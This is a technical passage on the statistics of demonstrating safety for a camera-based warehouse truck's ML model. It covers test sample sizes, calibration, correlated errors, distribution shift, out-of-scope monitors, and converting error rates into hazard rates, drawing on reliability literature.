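| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, fifty groups need 13,407 cases each, about 30 times as many.

More groups make each certificate stricter. With fifty groups, each one gets a fiftieth of the permitted 5%, or 0.1%. The observed error rate then has to be about 3.1 standard errors (the typical size of chance variation) below the limit, instead of 1.6. The number of test cases needed grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups.

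The margin between the true rate and the limit has a much larger effect because chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. Raising the true rate from 5% to 9% cuts the margin from five percentage points to one, which requires about 25 times as many cases. Error rates near 10% also vary more by chance than rates near 5%, which explains part of the remaining difference.

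This comparison is per group, and every group needs its own cases, so the total still grows slightly faster than the number of groups. To prove the truck's limit separately for each of fifty aisles, the manufacturer would need about 6.2 million error-free accepted answers per aisle, or 311 million in all.

A manufacturer short of data could merge groups. In simulations, Priye and colleagues found that a planner who knew the true error rates could certify about 16 percentage points more of the traffic than one who balanced the number of cases per group. A planner who had to estimate the rates from limited data gained only half a percentage point. Merging can also make the certificate useless for its purpose, because a manufacturer that merges dim aisles with bright ones can no longer make any claim about the dim aisles alone.

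### Why calibration is no cheaper to show

Suppose the manufacturer sets the threshold at 0.999999 and wants to show that answers scoring that high are wrong at most once in a million. It needs 3 million error-free answers in that score range. The model scores that high in only 35% of decisions, so the manufacturer has to collect about 8.6 million decisions, nearly three times as many as for a direct count at a threshold of 0.999. Millions of answers with scores around 0.9 would help only if the manufacturer assumed that the curve from scores to frequencies has the same shape at the top, where the manufacturer has no data.

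Theoretical results agree. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proposes a measure of miscalibration that engineers can estimate to within ε from a number of independent examples proportional to 1/ε². *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) proves that this many examples are not enough for some other measures.

Calibration for many groups can take even more examples. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), learning a predictor with an average calibration error of at most ε takes about 1/ε² examples. If the predictor must also be calibrated on a list of groups that grows as ε shrinks, learning it takes about 1/ε³. Checking a finished predictor takes fewer examples but may require an infeasible amount of computation. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives a method that needs on the order of 1/ε² examples,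 with additional factors for the number of different scores and the variety of groups, but the number of optimisation problems it must solve doubles with each additional score value. The paper also proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no fast algorithm can always come close to the exact answer.

The earlier bound on the truck's hazard rate required a calibration error ε below one in a million over all answers. At that limit, 1/ε² is a trillion examples, which would take a truck making 100 decisions an hour more than a million years to collect.

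This figure is too high for the truck, because most of the required sample comes from answers in the middle of the scale. Answers scored 0.6 are wrong about four times in ten, and their measured error rate varies so much by chance that estimating it to one part in a million takes an enormous sample. Near the top of the scale, errors are rare and the zero-error rule applies. Checking only the accepted answers brings the requirement back to about 3 million.

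### What counts as one case

The rule requires independent cases, and a data set usually has far fewer of these than images. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 2.7 million in 75 hours. If each scene lasts 30 seconds, the data set contains 300 nearly identical images of each of 9,000 scenes. If the model misses a person in the first image of a scene, it will probably miss the same person in many of the others.

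The standard correction for such clusters divides the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of images per scene and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same scene. With 300 images per scene and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is about 31, so 2.7 million images are equivalent to roughly 87,000 independent ones. An error-free test would then support a limit of about 34 errors per million instead of 1.1. If the correlation is 1, only the 9,000 scenes count, and the limit rises to about 333 errors per million.

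Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision of a safety monitor as one case, rather than each sensor reading. This removes some repetition, but they note that successive decisions can still depend on one another. In their illustrative log, six consecutive decisions concern a vehicle approaching another as the distance between them falls from 24.6 to 20.9 metres, and two of those decisions are wrong.

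Failures come in clusters for several reasons. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe inputs that drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while. An error can also corrupt the program's memory, or conditions can become steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. The truck's model has no memory between images, but the truck's surroundings can change slowly, for example when the sun shines through a loading door.

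Salako and Zhao model an assessor who suspects that test results depend on one another. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but that in some scenarios an error-free test justifies less confidence than a test with a few failures. This is probably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering, while after an error-free run the system may not yet have entered the region where its failures cluster.

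Collecting many scenes from the same few sites also reduces the effective sample size. Suppose the manufacturer collects 2.7 million independent scenes in ten warehouses, and the model meets its target in all ten. For a claim about warehouses in general, the sample size is ten. At the 95% confidence level, the model could still miss its target in up to 26% of similar warehouses. Lowering this bound to 5% would require the model to meet its target in 59 out of 59 warehouses, even if the manufacturer chose them at random.

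If developers use the errors in a test set to repair the model, none of those images count toward the sample any more, because they no longer give a fair test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the software. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired version except to run it for a long time. For the truck, this means another 2.7 million accepted answers from new images.

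### The classic limits on testing

Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

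They also considered whether engineers could learn more quickly by removing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the most frequent faults appear first, leaving the rare ones.

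Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But testing can't confirm that independence. Butler and Finelli describe versions that would fail together once in ten billion hours if independent, but actually do so once in ten million hours. After 100 years of testing, engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure and might conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independent versions would have.

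Taking credit for the laser scanner reduces the truck's test from 300 million error-free decisions to 3 million. That credit depends on the scanner catching 99% of the errors that the camera makes, but both sensors may miss a person half hidden behind a pallet.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They treat the failure rate as uncertain and start from a prior belief meant to represent ignorance. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

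*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

The system therefore has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without a failure. If it has run for 1,000 hours, its chance of running another million without a failure is about 0.1%.

Neither paper shows that testing the truck is impossible. Butler and Finelli reserve the word "ultrareliability" for rates below 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and the truck's target is 10⁻⁶. They also make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. At 0.1 seconds per stored image, a computer could run the truck's model on 3 million images in three and a half days. Collecting 3 million independent scenes and finding the right answer for each would be harder.

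In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a later review of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini complain that other writers credit them with fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They say they set no such limit, because what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can collect. IEC 61508 does not resolve the problem. According to Daniels and Tudor, one part strongly recommends statistical testing at the highest safety level, while another notes that this testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability.

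### Ways to need fewer cases

**Prior evidence.** An assessor who already has good reason to trust a model may accept a shorter test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that choosing a prior belief is difficult because the conclusion depends heavily on it when there are few or no failures. The paper uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence can support, then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

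Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the truck's error rate is at most a tenth of the limit. The most pessimistic prior puts 90% probability at exactly a tenth of the limit and 10% just above the limit. After *n* error-free accepted answers, the odds that the truck meets the limit are 9 × *e*^(*n* × 0.000001). For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 750,000 answers instead of 2.7 million. If the assessor is only 50% sure, the test takes 2.9 million answers, so the prior doesn't shorten it.

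Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), likewise conclude that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount. But that confidence needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If ten earlier camera models all proved ten times better than the limit, this would justify about 92% confidence that the next one will too. But showing that even one of them was ten times better would take a larger test than the one the manufacturer wants to avoid. Dong and colleagues instead use evidence of how stable the network's answers are when inputs change slightly, but its value depends on correctly estimating which inputs the system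 will meet.

Computers can generate millions of warehouse scenes with people in known positions. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test software and the procedure that judges each answer are correct. For a camera model, the manufacturer must also show that simulated people cause the same mistakes as real ones, because a model that detects every simulated person may still miss a real one in creased grey overalls.

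**Importance sampling.** Most of the 3 million decisions show an empty floor, where "clear" can't be wrong. If someone stands in the truck's path in 1% of decisions, only about 30,000 of the images can reveal a hazardous error. The manufacturer could therefore test just 30,000 images, all with people in the path. If the truck accepts no wrong "clear" on these images, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most one in 10,000. Multiplied by the 1%, this gives at most one hazardous error per million decisions, as required.

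This reduction is valid only if people are in the path in 1% of decisions. If the true figure is 3%, the hazard rate is three times as high. The test images must also show people standing, kneeling or half hidden in the same proportions as in the warehouse. *Importance sampling* relaxes this second condition by including a larger share of difficult cases and weighting each result by the case's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test. If kneeling people are 2% of those in the path but half of the test images, each miss of a kneeling person counts as 0.04 of a miss. The weights require known frequencies, and the estimate leaves out any situation that nobody thought to include.

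**Evidence from operation.** A hundred trucks working 16 hours a day make 3 million decisions in about 19 days. The scanner would record most of the people the camera missed, so the manufacturer could count many of the errors without labelling every image. But the trucks would be driving among people before anyone had shown they were safe enough. Salako and Muhammad describe a staged approach by Bishop and colleagues in which operators start with a limited deployment and extend it as failure-free operation accumulates. This limits the early risk, provided that the software stays the same or the manufacturer can justify applying the earlier evidence to a new version.

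The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad give the example of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only the total of four errors does not show how many were of each kind. They show that even cautious use of such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

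## When conditions of use differ from the test data

A test supports a claim about the mix of scenes in that test. The third premise of the manufacturer's argument is that the warehouse will produce a similar mix when the truck is in use. Any difference between the two mixes is a *distribution shift*. How much a shift weakens the argument depends on what has changed, and most corrections work for only some kinds of change.

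### What can change

In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the truth about each input doesn't. Take the truck whose accepted answers are wrong 0.01% of the time by day and 0.91% of the time at night. With 10% of accepted answers given at night, the overall rate was 0.001. If the warehouse adds a night shift and that share rises to 50%, the rate becomes

0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0091 = 0.0046.

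The model's accuracy by day and by night has not changed. But if its scores have the same distribution at all hours, they still average 0.999, while only 99.54% of its answers are now right. The model was calibrated in the test but is overconfident in use. The manufacturer could have prevented this by calibrating day and night separately. The night scores would then have averaged about 0.991, and the truck would have rejected most of those answers.

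In a *label shift*, the true classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. Suppose the warehouse opens a second packing line, and people now stand in the truck's path in 3% of decisions instead of 1%. In the test, the truck accepted 90,000 of 100,000 answers and missed 90 of 1,000 people. If it still misses 9% of people, it will miss 270 of 3,000 in every 100,000 decisions. It will accept about 88,400 answers, so the accepted error rate will be about 0.0031.

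The odds of a clear path fall from 99:1 to about 32:1, a factor of 3.06, so the odds behind every "clear" score fall by the same factor. A score of 0.999, which used to mean odds of 999:1, now means about 326:1, or a probability of 0.9969.

In a *concept shift*, the inputs look the same but the right answer changes. Suppose the truck starts to carry wider pallets, so that someone standing just beside the old path is now in the way. If 0.5% of the accepted answers are for images that show such a person, those previously correct answers are now wrong, and the accepted error rate rises from 0.001 to 0.006. Nobody could discover the problem from the images and scores, because they haven't changed.

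Real changes mix the three. A new night shift brings darker images, perhaps fewer people, and perhaps different loads.

### Limiting how much more frequent a case can become

Call an image together with the truth about it a *case*. Suppose that no case is more than *w* times as frequent in use as it was in the test. Then the accepted wrong cases, added together, are also at most *w* times as frequent:

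remaining error rate in use ≤ *w* × remaining error rate in the test.

The truck's hazard rate is *D* × remaining error rate × *h*, so it also rises at most *w*-fold, provided that *D* and *h* stay the same.

The second packing line makes cases with people in the path three times as frequent, so *w* is 3, and the remaining error rate rises exactly threefold, from 0.0009 to 0.0027. The accepted error rate rises slightly more than threefold because the truck also accepts fewer answers. For the new night shift, *w* is 5 among the accepted answers, and their error rate rises 4.6-fold.

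The manufacturer can plan for such a change by aiming for a lower error rate in the test. To allow for *w* = 5, it has to show a remaining error rate of one in five million instead of one in a million. That takes 15 million decisions without an accepted error, or about 17 years of continuous driving by one truck.

A value for *w* is hard to defend because rare cases can quickly become common. If one in 100,000 of the people in the test images wore a green uniform, and a new contractor then dresses a tenth of the staff in green, *w* is 10,000. If nobody wore green in the test, no finite *w* exists. The wider pallets also leave no finite *w*, because a person beside the old path never counted as being in the way in the test.

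A known limit on *w* is not enough for a precise certificate if nobody knows which cases have become more frequent. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Certify or Refuse* for a question-answering system after a covariate shift. An operator wants to certify that at most a given share of the system's answers is wrong and that it answers at least a given share of the questions. If only a limit on *w* is known, no procedure can reliably identify the systems that meet both conditions, however much data it has. The *w*-fold rule avoids this problem only by assuming the worst case, so it will reject many systems that are good enough.

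In simulations of 1,024 settings, a method given the exact changes in frequencies certified 583, none falsely. A method that had to estimate the changes, for groups of cases fixed in advance, certified eight, and a baseline that assumed the worst shift within the limit certified none. Liu and colleagues also applied the estimating method to a real change, from one collection of reading questions to another based on news articles, and it did not certify the system.

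### Limiting the total difference

Another limit uses the *total variation distance* between the two mixes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. "The truck accepts a wrong answer" is such an event, so if the distance is *d*,

remaining error rate in use ≤ remaining error rate in the test + *d*.

Informally, *d* is the share of test cases that would have to change to match the mix in use. The same reasoning applies if we count only accepted answers. For the new night shift, *d* is 0.4 because 40% of accepted answers move from day to night. The limit on the error rate among accepted answers is 0.401, while the true rate is 0.0046.

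This bound is useful where the permitted error rate is high. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, apply it to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front. They record 500 errors of a program that predicts the car's next state, and choose a margin that should cover the next error 90% of the time. If conditions change by a distance *d*, their theorem still guarantees coverage of at least 90% minus *d*. With *d* at 0.02, the margin covers at least 88% of errors, but they don't measure *d*. Their list of conditions marks it as "assumed" and "not estimated".

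A claim of one error in a million requires *d* to be below one in a million. A truck that makes 100 decisions an hour takes 10,000 hours to make a million, and at most one of those decisions can come from a scene that the test mix lacked. If the test mix had no fog, a single afternoon of fog drifting in through a loading door would add about 400 such decisions.

An unfamiliar scene causes an error only if the truck reports "clear" when a person is there. If people stand in the path in only 1% of unfamiliar scenes, the truck can tolerate a hundred times as many of these scenes, or one in 10,000 decisions. The 1% needs its own evidence, however, because it would be far too low during an evacuation, when smoke and people fill the aisles together.

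It is hard to see how anyone could show that *d* is so small. For example, the left half of the image is brighter than the right in about half the scenes. Showing that the frequency of this one feature in use is within one in a million of its frequency in the test would take about a trillion images from use, and the many other features of the images would have to match too. Unlabelled images also can't reveal a concept shift, and images from past use may not represent conditions next year, which the safety case is about. In practice, *d* is an assumption about how well the warehouse controls its conditions, and no statistical test at this scale can replace it.

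### Reweighting the test data

If the manufacturer knows how the mix has changed, it can correct the test result without collecting new data. *Reweighting* does this by weighting each accepted answer, as in importance sampling, by how frequent its condition is in use divided by how frequent it was in the test. For the new night shift, each night answer gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each day answer gets 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted error rate is 0.0046, which is the true rate in use.

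Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 90,000 accepted answers, 9,000 of them from the night, it is 32,400, so the test is about as precise as an unweighted one a third of its size. The calculation should include only the accepted answers. In one family of simulations by Liu and colleagues, the number of labelled cases needed for a certificate was closely related to this measure computed over accepted cases (rank correlation 0.94), but had almost no relation to it computed over all cases (0.03).

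Reweighting, like importance sampling, misses any case absent from the test, and it needs correct frequency ratios. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee for reweighted data when the ratios are known, and notes that estimating them adds an error the proof doesn't cover.

A label shift is easier to correct because only the base rates have to be known, and they can be estimated from the truck's own records. In the test, the truck stopped in 91% of decisions with a person in its path and in about 9.2% of decisions with a clear floor. People were in the path in 1% of decisions, so it stopped in 10% of all decisions. If that share rises to 3%, it stops in about 11.6%. The warehouse manager, who sees stops rise from 10 to 11.6 per hour, can solve for the base rate and get 3% without labelling any images.

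However, this calculation works only if nothing but the base rate has changed. A dirty lens can also raise the number of stops to 11.6 an hour. The calculation would then give a base rate of 3% when the true rate is still 1%, and it would not show how many people the dirty lens hides.

### Labelling new cases

The other repair is to collect cases under the new conditions, label them, and recalibrate the scores or repeat the error count. This works for all three kinds of shift, and the manufacturer doesn't need to know what has changed or by how much. With wider pallets, the people who label the images only have to know the new width.

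The manufacturer needs enough new cases from the new mix. The truck's target again requires about 2.7 million accepted answers without an error. A hundred trucks working 16 hours a day need about 19 days to collect them, so conditions must stay the same for longer than that, and the trucks must meanwhile run in some safer way. If the warehouse changes every month, the manufacturer will spend most of its time collecting new cases.

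Some systems can check their predictions during use. A cruise control predicts the car's state a tenth of a second ahead, and the prediction can soon be compared with the actual state. Zhou and colleagues used these comparisons to update the margin while driving. Two of the updating rules covered only 83.6% and 84.3% of the prediction errors, short of the 90% target. Setting a minimum margin from the original data raised coverage to just over 90% but didn't make the drives any safer. In one comparison on 180 simulated drives, a well-chosen fixed margin kept 162 safe and the adaptive one 158, a difference that could be due to chance. Frequent updating is therefore not obviously better than a generous margin from the start.

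### An experiment with both repairs

Priye and colleagues tested the two repairs on classifiers that sort requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the known categories, so the classifier can't answer them correctly. A certificate was meant to guarantee that at least 90% of accepted answers would be right.

Priye and colleagues first raised the share of out-of-scope requests from 6.25%, the level in their usual evaluation data, to 30%. Under this label shift, only 75.3% of the answers accepted at the old threshold were right, so the error rate was about two and a half times the permitted 10%. For the concept shift, they left the requests unchanged and turned a fraction of the confident right answers into errors.

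| Change | Repair | Accepted answers that were right | Share of requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting, exact ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting, estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept shift, 5% severity | Fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Concept shift, 10% severity | Fresh labels | No certificate | None |

Reweighting met the 90% target only with the exact ratios, which an operator rarely has. With estimated ratios, the classifier accepted more requests but missed the target, and the operator could not have detected this from its output. Reweighting by input can't correct the concept shift, because the inputs haven't changed. Fresh labels did correct it, but the classifier then accepted roughly half as many requests. When the shift was twice as severe, the new data supported no certificate, so the classifier had to reject everything.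 This is the right outcome for a safety case, though it would leave the operator without a working product.

They also tried a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for a change at 40 points. It detected a concept shift of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. The certificate in this experiment allowed an error rate of one in ten, and slow detection is a much greater problem at the truck's rates.

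Suppose a change in the warehouse makes the truck's remaining error rate ten times too high, at one in 100,000 decisions. If staff label 5% of the decisions, or five an hour, they will find the first error after 20,000 hours on average. The laser scanner detects 99% of the errors without any labelling, so the first one should show up after about 1,000 hours. Even so, a single error doesn't prove that the rate has changed.

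### Calibration in darkness and with faulty steering

Confidence scores become unreliable when conditions change. Ovadia and colleagues made the standard comparison in 2019 with the models of that time, and later papers still cite it for this finding. The more useful question now is how large the effect is for a given system and whether anything corrects it.

Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, measured confidence calibration on a small camera-driven car on an indoor track. A network used one camera image to estimate the chance that the car would still be safely on the track up to 50 frames later. They trained it on normal driving, then tested it under four conditions absent from the training data: darkness, blur, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and delayed processing.

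Averaged over the four conditions, the calibration error of the uncorrected scores was 0.274. Temperature scaling, with a constant fitted to normal driving, reduced it only to 0.218. In darkness alone, the error was 0.365 before scaling and 0.305 after. The scores also became worse at ranking safe cases above unsafe ones, which recalibration by a single constant can't fix. A randomly chosen safe case scored higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one about 94% of the time on normal images but 68% of the time in darkness, and guessing would give 50%.

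Their own method first measures how unusual an image is. A second network, trained on normal driving, compresses and rebuilds each image, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. The method then divides the raw output by a constant that is larger for more unusual images. If it doubled the constant for the truck, a gap of 7 between the two raw numbers would become 3.5, the score would fall from 0.9991 to 0.971, and the truck would stop.

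This method, which also averages the predictions over slightly altered copies of each image, cut the average calibration error under unusual conditions to 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method. The 0.116 is about the same as the method's error in normal driving (0.121), but it is still some 100,000 times the error rate that the truck's target allows. The method also assumes that a given degree of unusualness means the same loss of reliability, whatever caused it. Mao and colleagues state this assumption but don't claim to have verified it.

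A shift can also lower a model's confidence, which makes a system that applies a threshold to it more cautious. Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026) built a system that checks farmers' photographs of maize for insurance claims, described in *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*. One model estimates the probability of damage, and every photograph above a threshold goes to a second, more specialised model. When they degraded the photographs with noise, blur or changed colours, more of them went to the second model.

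Hagbe and colleagues present this as a system that errs on the side of consultation, as the truck's fallback should. However, their second model always received the clean version of each photograph, so its steady performance in the test wouldn't carry over to a phone with a scratched lens. They claim no guarantee under arbitrary shift. The darkened car and degraded maize examples conflict, so the manufacturer can't assume that unfamiliar conditions will lower its own model's confidence.

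### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A manufacturer can reply that the truck will stop when it meets something unfamiliar. A monitor compares each image with the test data, and if the image is too different, the truck doesn't use the model's answer. The test result then has to hold only for images similar to the test data, for which it was already valid.

A monitor can control errors outside the operating scope if it catches nearly all of them. Suppose one decision in 1,000 falls outside the scope, and each is an error unless the monitor stops the truck. To hold these errors to one in a million decisions, the monitor has to catch 99.9% of the out-of-scope decisions, and that leaves no allowance for errors on familiar images. Under the zero-error rule, showing a 99.9% detection rate requires the monitor to catch every one of about 3,000 unfamiliar scenes.

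Kläs and colleagues explain why nobody can carry out that test properly. The 3,000 scenes would have to be a fair sample of the unfamiliar scenes the truck will meet, and engineers only have a fair sample of the familiar ones. They can therefore measure how often a monitor stops the truck unnecessarily. They can also compare two monitors on the same collection of odd images, but they can't measure an absolute detection rate. Kläs and colleagues know of no reasonable way to justify such a rate for advanced monitors and consider it questionable to use one in a quantitative argument. They still recommend installing these monitors as a last line of defence against whatever the safety analysis overlooked.

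In the tests by Mao and colleagues, the model's own confidence was barely useful for telling unusual conditions from normal ones. The model was less confident on an unusual image than on a normal one only about 54% of the time. The reconstruction score and a second score based on the steering did much better, at 83%. The images alone were enough to detect most of the steering and timing faults, because a badly steered car soon sees views of the track that it has never seen before.

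However, 83% is far too low for the truck. If the monitor's scores for normal and unusual images followed two bell curves of equal width, a setting that caught 99.9% of the unusual images would also stop the truck for about 96% of the normal ones. The figure also applies only to the four disturbances that the researchers chose, so we can't infer from it how the monitor would do on others.

Adding a signal for unfamiliar inputs can make a confidence score worse when conditions of use match the test data. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how far each image's internal representation lay from the typical one for its predicted class. The 5,000 test answers ranked highest by a score based only on the model's output probabilities included eight errors. The top 5,000 included 48 errors when ranked by the distance score and 34 when ranked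 by a combination of the two. With 250 labelled images, the scores based on output probabilities were enough to certify an error rate of 5% for about 71% of the test images, but neither the distance score nor the combination was enough to certify that rate.

This result shows that adding a signal for unfamiliar images also changes which familiar ones the truck accepts, so the manufacturer has to count the errors again after adding it. The result doesn't show how well the distance detects a shift, because Gogulapati tested only on clean images and warns readers not to infer otherwise from the name. It also comes from one training run with a deliberately simple distance measure.

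Kläs and colleagues' position allows for monitors that check one known condition. In their stop-sign example, the component is meant for German roads, and they assume that half of the out-of-scope cases occur because the vehicle has left Germany. A GPS check should detect at least 99% of those, so the safety case may count 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases as caught. This number is defensible because engineers know what the check looks for and how often GPS is wrong.

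The truck can use the same approach. A light meter can stop it when an aisle is darker than any aisle in the test, and the manufacturer can measure how often the meter fails. Switches on the loading doors can detect when the doors are open and may be letting in daylight or fog. The manufacturer could also darken an aisle or smear the lens on purpose and measure how often a more advanced monitor detects each condition. Any condition not on the list of monitored conditions still counts as undetected. Wider pallets would also have to be on the list, with a sensor that measures the load, because a monitor can't detect them from the camera images.

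## From errors per decision to hazards per hour

The fifth premise of the manufacturer's argument concerns the factors that turn wrong answers into hazards. The truck's formula uses two of them as if they were known: a rate of 100 decisions an hour and a laser scanner miss rate of one wrong "clear" in 100. A manufacturer can get these factors wrong even if it has measured the camera model's error rate perfectly.

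### Exposure, misses and consequences

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) argues that safety cases for automated cars make claims about the car and about its detector without connecting them. For example, the template by Bloomfield and colleagues includes a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and a claim that the detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but no explanation of how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

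To close the gap, Salay and colleagues split the chance of a crash into three factors. *Exposure* is how often the car is in a situation where a detector error could cause a crash, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The *misperception rate* is how often the detector makes a harmful error or sequence of errors in those situations. The *crash rate* is how often such errors end in a crash. Engineers multiply the factors for each situation, sum the results, and add an allowance for unlisted situations.

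The truck's version counts hazards instead of crashes:

hazard rate = *D* × (share of decisions with a person in the path) × (miss rate) × (share of misses that the scanner doesn't catch).

The miss rate is the share of people in the path for whom the truck accepts "clear". If the truck makes 100 decisions an hour and a person is in the path in 1% of them, it meets one person an hour on average. A limit of one hazard per million hours therefore requires a miss rate of at most one in a million.

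Only dangerous errors belong in this calculation. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) considers a two-class classifier and calculates the probability of a dangerous failure only from the type of misclassification that is dangerous. Salay and colleagues go further and count a missed vehicle only if it is close enough to matter, for example within 20 metres. Similarly, missing a person doesn't matter yet if the truck won't reach them before its next decision. However, Kaindl and Kramer point out that the computer running the model can also break down, which adds hazards that image tests can't detect.

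Salay and colleagues turn a measured misperception rate into an upper limit by adding a margin based on the normal distribution. This margin is inadequate for rare errors, although they accept it for tests of more than 30 images. If the test finds no errors, the margin is zero, so the upper limit is also zero, however small the test was. The exact upper limit after 3,000 images without an error is still one in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level.

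### From "clear, given a person" to "a person, given clear"

A calibrated score gives the chance that a person is there when the model reports "clear". A test on images of people gives the chance that the model reports "clear" when a person is there. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(person | accepted "clear") = P(accepted "clear" | person) × P(person) ÷ P(accepted "clear").

For a truck that just meets its target, this is 0.0001 × 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1 in a million, which is the basic formula's limit on the accepted error rate. A manufacturer that confuses the two chances will be wrong by a factor of 90.

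The difference also matters when the truck moves to another site. In the next table, the miss rate is still one in 10,000, and we assume that the truck accepts about 91% of its answers when the floor is clear.

| Decisions with a person in the path | Accepted "clear" answers that are wrong | Hazards per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11 in a million | 0.0000001 |
| 1% | 1.1 in a million | 0.000001 |
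| 5% | 5.8 in a million | 0.000005 |
| 20% | 28 in a million | 0.00002 |

This is the same label shift that the second packing line caused, so the old scores are overconfident at a busier site. The miss rate still applies there, and the manufacturer only has to count how often people get in the way. Measuring the rate of a 1% event takes far less data than measuring the rate of a one-in-a-million event.

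Exposure and image quality may be linked, however. Salay and colleagues give the example of rain, which makes roads slippery and reduces visibility. In the warehouse, people may gather at the loading door when a lorry arrives, while the open door lets in glare. Suppose glare affects 10% of all decisions but 40% of those with a person in the path, and the model is ten times as likely to miss a person in glare. An engineer who uses the 10% figure gets an average miss rate 1.9 times the rate without glare, but the true factor is 4.6.

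### The stop-sign calculation

Kläs and colleagues provide the most complete published calculation of this kind. Their target is for the component to miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs, at a 99.99% confidence level. It passes a test on 100,000 images if it misses fewer than 149 signs. The target is per stop sign, so the hourly rate also depends on how many signs the car passes. At a 0.2% miss rate, a car that passes ten stop signs an hour could miss one every 50 hours, before other safety measures reduce the danger.

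The figure of 149 holds only if nothing complicates the test. They then add four terms.

**Use outside the operating scope.** Suppose 0.05% of the stop signs are out of scope, because Germany has redesigned the sign or the car has crossed into France. Nobody can test such cases fairly, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component misses every one. That leaves 0.15% for in-scope misses. They base the 0.05% on fleet data and expert judgement, and expect it to grow as streets and signs change. If it reached 0.2%, no test result would be good enough.

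A run-time check that flags 30% of the misses raises the limit, because only the misses it doesn't flag are counted. The new limit is 0.0015 ÷ (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30), or about 0.21%.

The GPS check from the previous section detects and removes 49.5% of the out-of-scope cases, which raises the limit to 0.25%.

If some test images have wrong labels, the test may have counted misses as correct answers. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a miss, so wrong labels on 0.1% of the images lower the limit by 0.1 percentage points in every case.

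| Terms included | Limit on the tested miss rate, perfect labels | Limit, 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Plus out-of-scope use | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Plus warnings at run time | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Plus out-of-scope detection | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The tested miss rate in this table is the upper bound from the test, not the observed rate. Wrong labels therefore reduce the number of misses permitted in the first row from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. In the second row, the 0.05% limit permits only 25.

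Label quality matters even more for the truck. Its permitted miss rate is one in 10,000, and a test with no misses on 30,000 images of people would be enough to show that it meets this limit. If one label in 20,000 is wrong, label errors use up half the permitted rate and the test needs 60,000 images. No test can succeed if one label in 10,000 is wrong, because label errors then use up the whole permitted rate.

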